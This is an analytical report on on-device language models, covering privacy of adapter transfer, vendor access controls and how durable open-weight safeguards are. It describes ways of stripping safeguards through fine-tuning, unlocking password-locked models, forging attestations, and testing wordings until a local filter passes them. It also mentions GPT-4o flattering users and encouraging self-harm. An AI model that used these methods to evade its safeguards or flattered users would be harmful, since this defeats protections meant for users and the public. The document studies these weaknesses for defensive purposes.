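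Deleting the tags only partly protects the user. Heirloom works well with stored descriptions because the old model often reproduces the user's own tags for films it was trained on. A thief who copied the adapter, its base model and the descriptions could run Heirloom's first step and recover many of the deleted tags.

Deleting the descriptions as well would make this harder, but personal information can still pass to the new model. With public descriptions, Heirloom raised accuracy on the smaller Qwen model from 38.9% to 53.8%, almost as high as before the upgrade. The old model's answers reflected the user's preferences even though the questions contained nothing about the user. If a phone sent those answers to the vendor, the vendor could use them to train its own imitation of the personal model.

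Transfer can also undermine earlier deletions. If the user deleted some messages and the phone did not rebuild its adapter, transfer could pass on what the adapter had learned from them, at this upgrade and each later one. Retraining would avoid this because it would use only the remaining messages. Nobody knows how much would survive transfer, because Chen and colleagues tested single upgrades and did not try to extract training records from the new adapters. Habits seem more likely to survive than a detail mentioned once, since the new adapter learns only from the old model's answers to a limited set of prompts.

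A phone that has deleted the labels can also no longer remove one conversation from the adapter by retraining on the rest. The user would have to keep the whole adapter or delete it. Keeping the labelled history allows selective deletion, but it is a risk if someone breaks into the phone.

Retraining seems the better choice for an adapter that learns from messages the user keeps anyway. The user's own replies serve as the labels, so the phone needs no extra records, and retraining leaves out messages the user has already deleted. Transfer makes more sense when an app would otherwise keep a log of the user's choices solely for training. In either case, the phone should delete the old adapter and its backups after the upgrade. Even if the adapter doesn't work with the new base, anyone who obtains a copy can still run it on the old base, which is available to download if it is an open model.

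### Whether earlier safety tests still apply

A safety test of a model with an adapter covers the combined weights, W + BA. If the vendor replaces W, the result is a different model, and neither the old test nor a test of the new base alone shows how it will behave. Apple told app makers to evaluate their adapters, including for safety, for each model version. Its February 2026 update also changed the guardrails, the filters around the model, to block harmless content less often. An app maker's earlier tests could therefore have been out of date even if the model had stayed the same.

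Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on film tags rose by 1.9 points after the transfer to Qwen3.5-2B, yet the new model got wrong 14% of the answers that the old one had got right. They did no safety tests, and refusals of dangerous requests may change more or less often than film tags do. Still, a tester cannot assume that refusals are unchanged just because the overall score is.

Transfer also trains the new model only on prompts for the user's task, so the new model does not learn how the old one responded to dangerous requests. Whether it refuses them depends on the new base model and on how much the new fine-tuning weakens its refusals. Transfer can also preserve errors. Chen and colleagues found that Heirloom tended to keep the old model's wrong answers along with its right ones, while retraining corrected more of the wrong ones.

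An app maker can test one new adapter before sending it to everyone, but each user's personal adapter is different, and the vendor should not be able to read it. Before release, the vendor could test the new base with adapters from volunteers or invented users. Each phone could then run a fixed set of safety prompts on its own new adapter and use the general adapter if the personal one failed. The old 4-billion-weight model on the OnePlus 15 took about nine minutes to process 512 film descriptions, so a few hundred short multiple-choice tests would add little time to an overnight upgrade. Tests with full written answers would take longer, and the phone would need a reliable way to judge them.

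## Who controls when and where the model runs

A model file does nothing until a program loads it and gives it a prompt. Where the weights are stored, where inference happens and who may start it are separate questions.

### Storage, inference and permission

Each case in the table involves a computer or phone that already holds a language model.

| Case | Where inference happens | Who starts it |
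|---|---|---|
| A website summarises an article with Gemini Nano in Chrome | On the user's computer | The website |
| The user asks a question in Chrome's AI Mode | On Google's servers | The user |
| Chrome checks a suspicious page for signs of a scam | On the computer, followed by a final check by a Google service | Chrome |
| An iPhone app sends a difficult question to Apple's larger model | On Apple's servers | The app |
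| A Windows app calls Phi Silica without Microsoft's token | Nowhere | Nobody |

AI Mode, the most visible AI feature in Chrome, does not use the 4 GB model on the user's disk. Having that model on the device therefore does not make AI Mode private.

The owner of the summarising website can remotely start inference on the user's device and collect the output, without ever receiving the weights. If the page uses Gemini Nano to summarise a letter the user is typing, the page also receives the summary and can upload it like anything else on the page. Local inference keeps the text from the model's developer, but not from the website that requested the summary.

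### Requests that leave the device

The privacy argument for local models assumes that training and inference both happen on the device. In a hybrid system, that assumption may hold for only some requests.

Apple's Foundation Models framework now lets apps use the model on the device, a larger model on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, or another company's model, such as Claude or Gemini. An app can also switch models in the middle of a session, so a diary app might answer one question on the phone and send the next to a server. The app maker writes the rule for choosing the model, so users cannot assume that a request stays on the phone just because the phone has a model.

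Some remote routes are riskier than others. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that a phone encrypts its request only for servers that can attest to running software Apple has published for inspection. Here attestation works in the user's favour, because the user's device checks the company's hardware. Since November 2025, Apple's App Store rules have required apps that share personal data with third-party AI to disclose this and get permission first.

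If the phone sends a question to a server, the user's personal adapter stays on the phone. To get a personalised answer from the server, the app has to send the adapter too, or put some of the user's records in the prompt. The requests that most need a large model could therefore expose the most personal data.

Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes a Google support page saying that features that "do not rely on on-device Generative models" may keep working after the user removes those models from Chrome. A cautious user who switches off "On-device AI" could therefore be left with only the features that run elsewhere and send data to Google. Google tells administrators that the default setting for consumers allows it to use data from Chrome's AI features to improve its models. That guidance covers AI features generally, so it isn't evidence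 that prompts to Gemini Nano reach Google.

Users can disconnect the device from the internet and try the feature. If it works, the device can do the inference itself. But the app may still use a server when there is a connection, or upload the result later.

### The sentence missing from Chrome's settings

In May 2026, in the same week as his report on Chrome's automatic download, Hanff wrote on That Privacy Guy that Google had quietly withdrawn a privacy promise. The description of Chrome's "On-device AI" setting had said that features like scam detection could use models that run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". The newer version omitted the quoted phrase. heise online's *Chrome* confirmed on one of its own Macs that the wording changed between versions 147 and 148, but called the purpose of the change unclear.

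Hanff sees only three plausible reasons: the promise was false when Google made it, Google is about to start sending data, or its lawyers did not want to defend the promise. He considers all three bad faith.

Google's description of scam detection suggests a less dramatic reason. When a page shows certain warning signs, such as taking control of the keyboard, Chrome runs Gemini Nano on the page's contents to identify things like the page's purpose. According to Google, Chrome then sends the results to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, for the final verdict. The old sentence was accurate about the model, which runs locally, but misleading about scam detection, the one feature it named, because most readers would have taken it to mean that nothing about the page left their computer.

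This is close to Hanff's first explanation, except that Google had described the transfer openly. It also supports his complaint that people could have relied on the sentence when deciding to leave the setting on.

Version 148 also opened the model to ordinary websites. From then on, a site could pass a user's text to Gemini Nano and send the answer to its own server. That server would be Google's if the site belonged to Google, so the old promise would have been too broad for this use as well.

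Little evidence supports the idea that Google had started to collect prompts. In its reply about the download that same month, Google repeated that the model works without sending users' data to the cloud. Mint Security, a security firm, quotes a similar promise from Chrome's documentation after version 148 came out: "No data is sent to Google or any third party when using the model." That sentence has the same weakness as the old one, because it covers the use of the model but not what a feature or website does with the output. A better description in the settings would name the features that send results to Google and list what they send.

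### The vendors' conditions of access

Vendors attach conditions to the use of their built-in models, and the conditions fall mostly on app makers and websites.

Apple's entitlement for adapters matters much less now that Apple has dropped adapters in version 27. For ordinary use of the model, Apple relies on terms that list forbidden purposes and on guardrails that check both the prompt and the response. If the guardrails block either one, the app gets an error instead of an answer. App makers can't remove the guardrails, though Apple offers a more permissive mode for tasks that transform text the user supplies. Apple also warns that some features may be unavailable in some regions because of local law.

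Microsoft classes the interface to Phi Silica as a "Limited Access Feature". An app maker fills in a form to request an unlock token, and Microsoft decides whether to grant it. The Windows user has no part in this process, so a person who owns a PC with the model on it may still be unable to use a particular app because Microsoft has not approved the app's maker. Phi Silica's features are also not available in China, and adapters run only on Copilot+ PCs with Arm processors.

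Android's rules have more to do with sharing the phone's resources. When Google opened Gemini Nano to Android apps in 2025, it let an app run the model only while the app was on screen, and it gave each app a quota, with an error if the app exceeded it. These limits protect the battery and prevent an app from using the model all night without the user knowing.

Chrome is more open. According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), any page the user visits can call the model by default, and so can embedded frames from the same site. An embedded frame from another site, such as an advertisement, needs permission from the page that contains it. A site can also refuse access to all outside frames at once, according to MDN's *Permissions-Policy*, a reference for web developers. Background scripts called web workers cannot use the model.

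Users have little control over when websites download and run the model. A website can start the download only after the user does something, such as click. Google advises websites to tell the user about the download because it may take a while, but leaves the notice to the site. A site needs the user's permission to use the camera, but Google's instructions include no such step for running the model. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* says that Chrome also doesn't show when a site is using the model or limit how often it does. If so, websites have more freedom with Gemini Nano than Android apps had in 2025.

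Employers have finer control than private users. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), the announcement that Chrome would open the model to websites, describes two policies for administrators. One prevents the download. The other blocks websites and extensions from using the model but leaves Chrome's own features working. The second policy would suit many private users, who might want scam detection but not want websites to run the model. However, the "On-device AI" switch in the ordinary settings can only turn the model on or off for all uses.

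Google also requires web developers to acknowledge its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Web features do not normally come with one company's terms of use, and daily.dev reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, called this a worrying precedent. Mozilla's Jake Archibald also warned of "severe negative consequences" for compatibility between browsers, according to CyberInsider, because developers will write prompts to fit the quirks of one model. Google has no record of the prompts, which is good for privacy but makes the policy hard to enforce.

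In the discussion that followed Bogadi's announcement, Alex Russell of Microsoft's Edge team objected that applications could break when the model changed without a version number. Edge switched the function off for the time being. Reilly Grant, who works on Chrome, replied that the lack of a choice was deliberate: "The browser picks the model." Grant explained that one shared model saves users from downloading a separate one for every site. A site can still supply its own model and run it in the browser, but this requires a large download. When a site uses the built-in model, the site starts inference, Google or another browser maker chooses the weights, and the model runs on the user's computer.

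All these conditions apply at the official interface. They do not bind someone who has extracted the weights and runs them in other software.

### Keys, permits and locked models

A developer who wants control beyond the interface has three main ways to make the weights useless without something else that the developer supplies.

One is to release the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation:

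1. The developer's server sends the device a fresh random number, so that a recording of an earlier reply will not work.
2. The device's hardware signs that number together with a hash of the software it has started, using a secret key from the factory.
3. The server checks the signature and looks for the hash on its list of approved software.
4. If both are in order, the server encrypts the model's key so that only this device's TEE can read it.

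This assumes that the factory key is secret and that the approved software has no exploitable bug. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that the factory key can leak. Their attack, WireTap, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe an Intel server's memory traffic and recover the key that signs attestations, which let them forge replies. Phones have different hardware, so the attack does not carry over directly, but a phone's owner has the physical access it requires.

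Once the TEE has stored the model's key, the model can run offline indefinitely, and the developer cannot take the key back. If the developer goes out of business, phones that already have the key can still run the model, but new or reset phones cannot obtain it. A developer could instead require attestation every time the model starts, but the model would then stop working as soon as the phone lost its connection.

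Another method is a permit with an end date, like the 30-day permit in the example of the faulty health adapter. The developer signs the permit, which names the model, the device and the last day of use. Before each run, the device checks the signature and the date. This works only if the owner cannot remove the check or turn back the clock. On most phones, the owner can change the date in the settings, so the device needs a protected clock or, at least, a record in the TEE of the latest date its clock has reached.

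A permit of this kind expires if the device stays offline, and if the company closes, every user's permit expires. The same thing happened to customers of Microsoft's e-book store, which closed in 2019. The books they had bought stopped opening that July. Microsoft gave refunds, but a refund would do little for someone who lost a personal adapter trained over several years. A company could prevent this by giving a third party a permanent permit to release if the company closes.

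The remaining method builds access control into the model's weights. The developer trains the model to answer well when the prompt contains a secret password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. This needs no server, so it works offline and keeps working if the developer shuts down. However, every legitimate copy needs the password, and if the password leaks once, it can be used to unlock any copy.

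This kind of lock appears to be weak. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built password-locked models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) to find out whether testers could uncover abilities that a model hides. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore the full ability without the password, and it could even restore abilities that the examples did not cover. A thief with the weights can do the same fine-tuning, so the lock would stop only people who try to use the copied file unmodified.

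### What developers and users can claim

Developers can defend these controls as a way to prevent misuse, but the argument is strong only where the fine-tuned model can do something dangerous that open models of its size cannot. Otherwise, anyone determined to misuse a small language model can download an open one such as Gemma. Requiring a token or agreement to terms still makes careless app makers think about what they are building, and a vendor can withdraw permission from an app that causes harm.

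Licensing is a better reason to require a permit. A firm that rents out a specialised model for a monthly fee can fairly expect the model to stop running when the customer stops paying, and a permit enforces this without the firm having to inspect the customer's prompts. A permit is hard to justify for a model that someone has bought outright.

Age limits are a good reason for a check, but the case for doing it online is weak because a parent can set a child's age on the phone and the phone can apply the limit itself. The developer does not need to learn who is using the model or when.

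A user's autonomy matters most when the model runs on their own hardware and they bear the risks. Continued use is especially important to people who depend on a model, such as someone with a disability who uses it to read or write. They need to know in advance whether the model can disappear. A web developer can't promise that Gemini Nano will remain available, because Google warns that Chrome may delete the model at any time, even while it is answering a prompt.

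If a device asks the developer for permission each time the model starts, the developer gets a record of when the person used it, even without seeing any prompts. For an app about addiction or domestic violence, that record is sensitive. With a 30-day permit, the device needs to contact the developer only about 12 times a year. If it renews the permit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has opened the app, those contacts reveal very little about when the person uses the model.

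Longer permits are better for privacy and for people with poor connections, but they weaken the developer's control. A permit's length is the longest time an honest user can stay offline and the longest time a withdrawn model can keep running. Short permits seem reasonable for rentals and for models whose mistakes could cause serious injury. Users could get a permanent key for everything else.

### A phone kept offline for five years

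Suppose someone sets up a phone in December 2026, disconnects it, and uses it until December 2031. The hardware keeps working, and the owner does not modify the system.

| Model | Can the owner still run it in 2031? | Who could have stopped it from a distance? |
|---|---|---|
| An open model in an app that needs no account | Yes | Nobody |
| An app maker's own model, run through Apple's Core AI | Yes, unless the app maker has added an online check | Only the app maker, through such a check |
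| Apple's built-in model | Probably, in apps already on the phone | Nobody, while the phone stays offline |
| A model whose key is already in the TEE | Yes, but only on this phone | Nobody |
| A model with a 30-day permit | No, it stops in January 2027 | The developer, simply by setting the end date |
| A model on a company's servers | No | The company, though the lack of a connection is enough |

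Chrome's interface to Gemini Nano does not yet work on phones, so the equivalent test needs a laptop. Disconnecting the laptop keeps Google from sending a new model, but it doesn't disable the rules already built into the browser. According to Google, Chrome deletes the model when free disk space falls too low, or when the user has not met certain conditions for 30 days, which can include how much the user or websites have used the model. Someone who didn't use the model for a couple of months might find it deleted and could not download it again without a connection.

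Whoever has the phone and can unlock it now has sole control over the models that still run. That person may be the owner, a partner who knows the passcode, or a thief. The owner can't have the vendor lock or erase the phone remotely, because the phone would never receive the command. The guardrails still work, but they haven't changed since 2026 and still have any faults that people have found since then.

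The owner keeps control only while the phone stays offline. If it goes online in 2031, the operating system may replace its model, and an app's maker may have withdrawn permission or may no longer exist.

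## Safeguards that still work when the developer does not run the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep correcting its safety measures while people use it. In April 2025, outside testers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had begun to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People download that model more than 3 million times a month from a single site, and OpenAI cannot take those copies back.

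The operator of a hosted model can do four things that a developer cannot do with weights on other people's devices:

- watch prompts and answers for signs of misuse
- suspend the account of someone who misuses the model
- change the model or its filters for everyone at once
- withdraw the model altogether

Platform vendors keep part of the last two powers through automatic updates, but only on devices that are online and unmodified. On other devices, the developer has to rely on safeguards that work without its help.

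### How much modification a safeguard survives

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls a safeguard durable if it cannot be removed by changing the weights, or is significantly harder than usual to remove that way. The paper compares safeguards to burglar-proof safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the rating does not cover longer attacks.

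A safeguard's durability is how well it survives a stated amount of modification by someone who holds the weights. Researchers usually state the amount in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. For a durability claim to be useful, they also need to compare the protected model with an unprotected one after the same number of steps and report whether the modified model still works, since an attacker gains nothing from a model that writes nonsense.

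Making a safeguard harder to remove stops helping once an attacker can more easily get a similar model without it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that no attacker will spend a large share of what the model originally cost to train, because for that money they could train their own without safeguards. A small general model reaches this point much sooner, because an attacker can download another one. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

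Qi and colleagues also ask separately whether a determined attacker can remove a safeguard and whether an average user might remove it by accident. Most research is about attackers, but accidents matter at least as much for personal adapters, because every user's phone would be changing its own model.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model is less likely to reveal dangerous facts if it never learned them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

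The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these words, over 91% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier can then sort the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. For the main training data, the team used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the documents. For a shorter final phase, the team tested the filter with and without the classifier, which reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

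O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to biological weapons. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the possible answers. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

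The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text it had removed. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers added the protection after the main training.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The research dataset used for their tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and it covers only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

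Filtering does not help if the prompt supplies the missing facts. In a test of 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. This is a significant gap on phones, where apps often add documents or search results to a prompt. It matters less when the information is easy to find, since anyone with a search tool can read it without a model.

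Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text do not reliably resist attempts to make them toxic, probably because insulting someone requires no rare knowledge. Filtering would therefore do little to stop a phone model from encouraging self-harm. Adding false biology to the training data often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them.

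Only the company that trains the base model can filter its main training data. An app maker that fine-tunes Gemma starts with a model trained on whatever Google left in the data, and can filter only the examples it adds. The people who developed this filter also ran the attacks on it, which makes the evidence less independent. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report that another team found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the results may depend heavily on how a developer filters the data.

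### Testing and limiting the model before release

A developer can test how dangerous a modified model could become by making a harmful version itself under controlled conditions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the modified versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. If the test was thorough, the durability of gpt-oss's safeguards matters less, because removing them does not produce a highly dangerous model.

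A test like this can show only what the testers managed to do, and OpenAI was judging its own product. Even so, Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. The same reasoning applies to a vendor's phone model, since an attacker who extracts the weights can modify them in the same ways.

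Developers can also limit what a model does inside an app. With guided generation, a feature of Apple's programming interface, the app specifies a format for the answer and the operating system makes the model's output follow it. If a film app allows only one of 15 tags as an answer, its users cannot get instructions for making a weapon, whatever the weights contain. This protects against misuse by the app's users but not by the app itself, because the app chooses the format.

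Staged release means giving a model to larger and larger groups while the developer watches for problems. An app maker might run a new adapter on its server for a month before sending it to phones. During that month, the app maker could monitor misuse and withdraw the adapter, but users would lose the privacy of local inference, and the app maker would need to tell them so.

Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping some of a model's layers on a server so that nobody can run the rest alone. The device must then contact the server for every piece of text, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Another option is to publish only an encrypted model that runs on encrypted inputs. Current software can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, about a hundredth the size of a phone's language model.

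### Refusals and attempts to make them last

Most developers use refusal training, which means fine-tuning a model to decline dangerous requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the resulting safety behaviour as shallow and cheap to reverse once someone has the weights. It cites researchers who undid the safety training of a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing.

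A likely reason is that refusal training teaches a model when to withhold an ability but does not remove it. Further training can then restore the ability with far less effort than teaching it from scratch. Filtering the training data avoids this weakness because the model learns much less of the ability in the first place.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make such safeguards harder to remove. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model, measures how far the attack succeeds, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would work less well. It looks for weights θ that minimise

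λ₁ · (average of L_attack after a simulated attack on θ) + λ₂ · L_useful(θ)

L_attack is high when a simulated attack recovers the dangerous ability, and L_useful is high when the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. The two λ values set how much each term counts. Without L_useful, the program could lower L_attack by ruining the model.

The choice of L_attack was crucial. When the team rewarded the model for making the attacker's predictions bad, the model learned to disrupt only the first few simulated steps, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding the model for spreading its probability over many possible next words eventually worked throughout the simulated attack. In tests against up to 26 attacks, the team reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues cite a later claim of resistance to 5,000 steps.

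Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar method called RepNoise, which tries to turn the model's internal response to harmful requests into random noise. They used only the kinds of attack that the designers had said their methods could withstand. Changing only the random order of the training examples made both defences fail in some runs. Small changes to the training software or the wording around the test questions also produced very different results. A designer who ran each attack once could therefore have reported a strong defence by luck.

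In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined what happens if the attacker continues for longer. They surveyed 15 defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes or stops early. They then tested six on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

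One defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, but the protected model was already much less capable at release than the unprotected version. In some other runs, the model became more harmful but also less useful. A few defences may therefore make an attack less rewarding without preventing it. The test used one set of harmful examples and one run for each combination, so it is better evidence that defences wear down than of which defence is best.

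A developer must finalize a model's weights before release, after which an attacker can fine-tune them for as long as they like. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this burdensome. They report that the strongest resistance confirmed by outside testers lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps. Tamper-resistant training might still be worthwhile if it stopped people with little patience or skill, but a phone vendor should not treat it as a reason to ship a model that would be dangerous without it.

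### Filters around the model

An app or operating system can check prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. These filters are usually separate, smaller models. Apple trains its own with examples in each supported language and sorts sensitive content into 6 categories and 58 subcategories, including slurs and controversial topics. It also keeps a list of terms that need special handling. For example, a slur in a prompt might trigger a warning in the writing tools. Apple can add a term to this list while it works on a fix for the model itself.

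A filter with its own weights stays the same when the main model changes, so it can still catch harmful answers. Suppose refusal training lets through 1 in 10 dangerous requests, and the output filter misses 1 in 20 of the harmful answers that result. Together they fail on 1 dangerous request in 200. If a personal adapter weakens the refusals so that 4 in 10 requests get through, the combined failure rate rises to 1 in 50, compared with 4 in 10 without the filter. This assumes that the filter is equally good at recognising the extra harmful answers, which may not be true if the adapter has also changed the model's style.

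Filters are poor at recognising harms that depend on who is involved. If a user's sister loses her job and asks the user to keep it secret, a filter without that context would classify an answer that mentions the job loss as harmless.

Someone who wants to evade a local filter can study it on their own device and try different wordings until one gets through, without the developer seeing the attempts. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the attack papers in their review covered such adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to mislead a model. None of the defence papers addressed them. An owner who can run the weights in other software does not need to evade the filter, because that software can leave it out.

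### When harmless changes weaken safety

People can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, even without meaning to. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites 2023 research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples that are unlike the rest of their dataset severely damages a model's safety.

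O'Brien and colleagues compared how well filtering and circuit breaking survive harmless fine-tuning. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects. The two safeguards had looked about equally good before release. The researchers then trained the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, using the same settings as in their attacks. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Filtering held up, and the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not improve.

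Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the new examples and usually does not penalize it for losing its ability to refuse dangerous requests, so changes that improve its predictions can damage its refusals without anyone noticing. Training on a user's personal history could be especially damaging, because people rarely refuse dangerous requests in messages to their friends.

Compression can also weaken a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues list quantisation, pruning and merging models among the changes that can impair safety, but note that researchers have mostly tested tamper resistance against fine-tuning alone. When Apple compressed the previous generation of its phone model from 16 bits per weight to 2, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 67.8 to 64.4, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85.1 to 82.3, even after Apple had trained an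 adapter to recover some of the lost quality. Neither test measures refusals, which could have changed by more or less than these scores. A developer who compresses a model therefore needs to repeat the safety tests on the compressed version, which is the one people will use.

Developers can reduce the damage from fine-tuning by mixing examples of good refusals into the training data. Apple includes safety examples when it trains adapters for its own features. A phone could do the same with examples the vendor supplies. Adding 40 examples to a history of 400 similar ones would lengthen training by only about 10%.

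### Personal adapters that nobody else has tested

A vendor that tests its base model with volunteers' adapters is likely to miss uncommon failures. Suppose 10 million phones each train an adapter, and 1 in 1,000 of these adapters makes the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. That would affect 10,000 people, yet a trial with 500 volunteers would have a 61% chance of finding no faulty adapters.

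Each phone would therefore have to test its own adapter, and to do so after every round of training, not only when the base model changes:

1. The vendor supplies a signed set of test prompts. It includes dangerous requests, and harmless ones that sound similar, so that the test also detects a model that refuses too much.
2. The phone runs every prompt twice, with the adapter switched on and off.
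3. It compares the results. For short tests it can compare the probability that the model begins with a refusal, and for longer answers it can use the output filter as a judge.
4. If the adapter has made the model clearly less safe, the phone retrains it with more refusal examples or deletes it.

The phone could also try a weaker version of the adapter. The adapted model uses W + BA, so multiplying BA by a number between 0 and 1 moves the model back towards the base. At 0 it is the original model, with its original refusals. This is another reason to keep a personal adapter separate instead of merging it into the base.

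A few dozen prompts would not be enough. An adapter that passes all 30 of 30 tests could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%. After 300 tests without a failure, a rate above 1% is unlikely, since a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of the dangerous requests people make, which no fixed list can be. The vendor should also vary the wording, because small changes strongly affected Qi and colleagues' results, and replace the prompts regularly so that nobody designs a training program just to pass them.

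The phone is the easiest place to test whether the model has memorised the user's secrets, because the training messages are already there. The phone can search them for account numbers and passwords and calculate the exposure of each, meaning how highly the model ranks the real value among all possible ones. An outside tester would have to collect the secrets that the test is meant to protect. The phone should also keep the results private, because a list of the secrets that the adapter has memorised would be useful to a thief.

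A vendor would still want to know how often adapters fail. Each phone could report only whether its adapter passed, using secure aggregation so that the vendor sees the total but not individual results. If failures rose after a base model update, the vendor could stop phones from training new adapters while it looked for the cause.

Local tests protect people from making a model unsafe by accident, but they do little against an owner who wants an unsafe model, since that person can skip them or train the adapter with other software. The tests also depend on what the vendor considers unsafe. A novelist or a nurse may have good reasons to want fewer refusals. It would help if the phone showed the user what had changed before deleting an adapter that took hours to train.

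### After release

Updates and recalls do not reach every copy, but developers can still collect reports of harm and warn users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sites that host models can also remove dangerous versions, which stops many casual users from getting them.

Incident reports matter more for local models because the developer has no record of what the model wrote. Apple collects feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its image app, and through a separate reporting tool for app makers. A developer that receives only the prompt and the bad answer may not be able to reproduce the problem if a personal adapter caused it. With the user's permission, the phone could repeat the prompt with the adapter switched off and add the result to the report. The developer would then know whether to look for the fault in the base model, without receiving the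 adapter.

It can also be hard to know whom to warn. Casper and colleagues describe methods for working out from a model's weights which earlier model it came from. If a popular base model proves faulty, these methods could help a hosting site find modified versions and notify the people who published them. Watermarks could also help if they survive the modifications. Neither approach finds unpublished copies.

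The table compares the safeguards against three people or programs with access to the model. The malicious app in the middle column uses the phone's built-in model and has not broken into the operating system.

| Safeguard | Ordinary user | Malicious app | Owner able to modify the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Good for knowledge, but not if the prompt supplies the facts | The same, but the app can supply the facts automatically | The most durable option, though enough new training can undo it |
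| Refusal training | Usually good, but a personal adapter may weaken it | Weaker, because the app can try many wordings | Very weak |
| Tamper-resistant training | Little extra benefit | Little extra benefit | Usually a delay |
| Filters in the app | Good for harms they recognise | None, because the app can leave them out | None |
| Filters in the operating system | Good for harms they recognise | Useful, but the app can look for wordings that pass | None once the weights run elsewhere |
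| Local tests of a new adapter | Good for large accidental changes | Little, because the app misuses the model without retraining it | None if the owner skips them |
| Updates and warnings | Good if the user installs or reads them | The vendor can fix the interface or block the app | Only if the owner chooses to act on them |

A determined owner can defeat filters, refusals and local tests, but these measures are still worthwhile because most people never modify their models. They fail for different reasons, so a vendor gains more from combining them than from perfecting one.

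### Whether small local models add much risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk as the amount by which releasing a model increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. People who think that small local models add little risk can argue as follows:

1. Anyone can already download open models that are about as capable.
2. Many of those models have no working safeguards.
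3. So an attacker who extracts or modifies a phone's model gains almost nothing.

The premises seem sound for a general model with a few billion weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports, but the agency advised the government to prepare to act if models became more capable. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss also supports this, since gpt-oss-120b has about six times as many weights as Apple's larger on-device model. However, size is only a rough guide to capability, because newer models often do more with the same number of weights.

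The main objection is that small additions to risk accumulate. The international experts' report warns that each release can look acceptable beside the previous one while the total risk grows substantially. If each of ten successive releases increases some kind of misuse by 5%, together they increase it by 63%. Comparing each release with the models already available will not reveal this growth, because every release raises the baseline for the next.

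That standard is rising quickly. In February 2026, the same report put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the gap at only several months. It also warned that some models might enable serious misuse if published, even with safeguards.

Both warnings mainly concern the most advanced open models, which are far too large for a phone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that even the ten most downloaded open models differ so much in capability and risk that policymakers should not judge them as one group. Companies also do not always fit one side of the debate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts OpenAI among companies that favour closed models, yet OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss.

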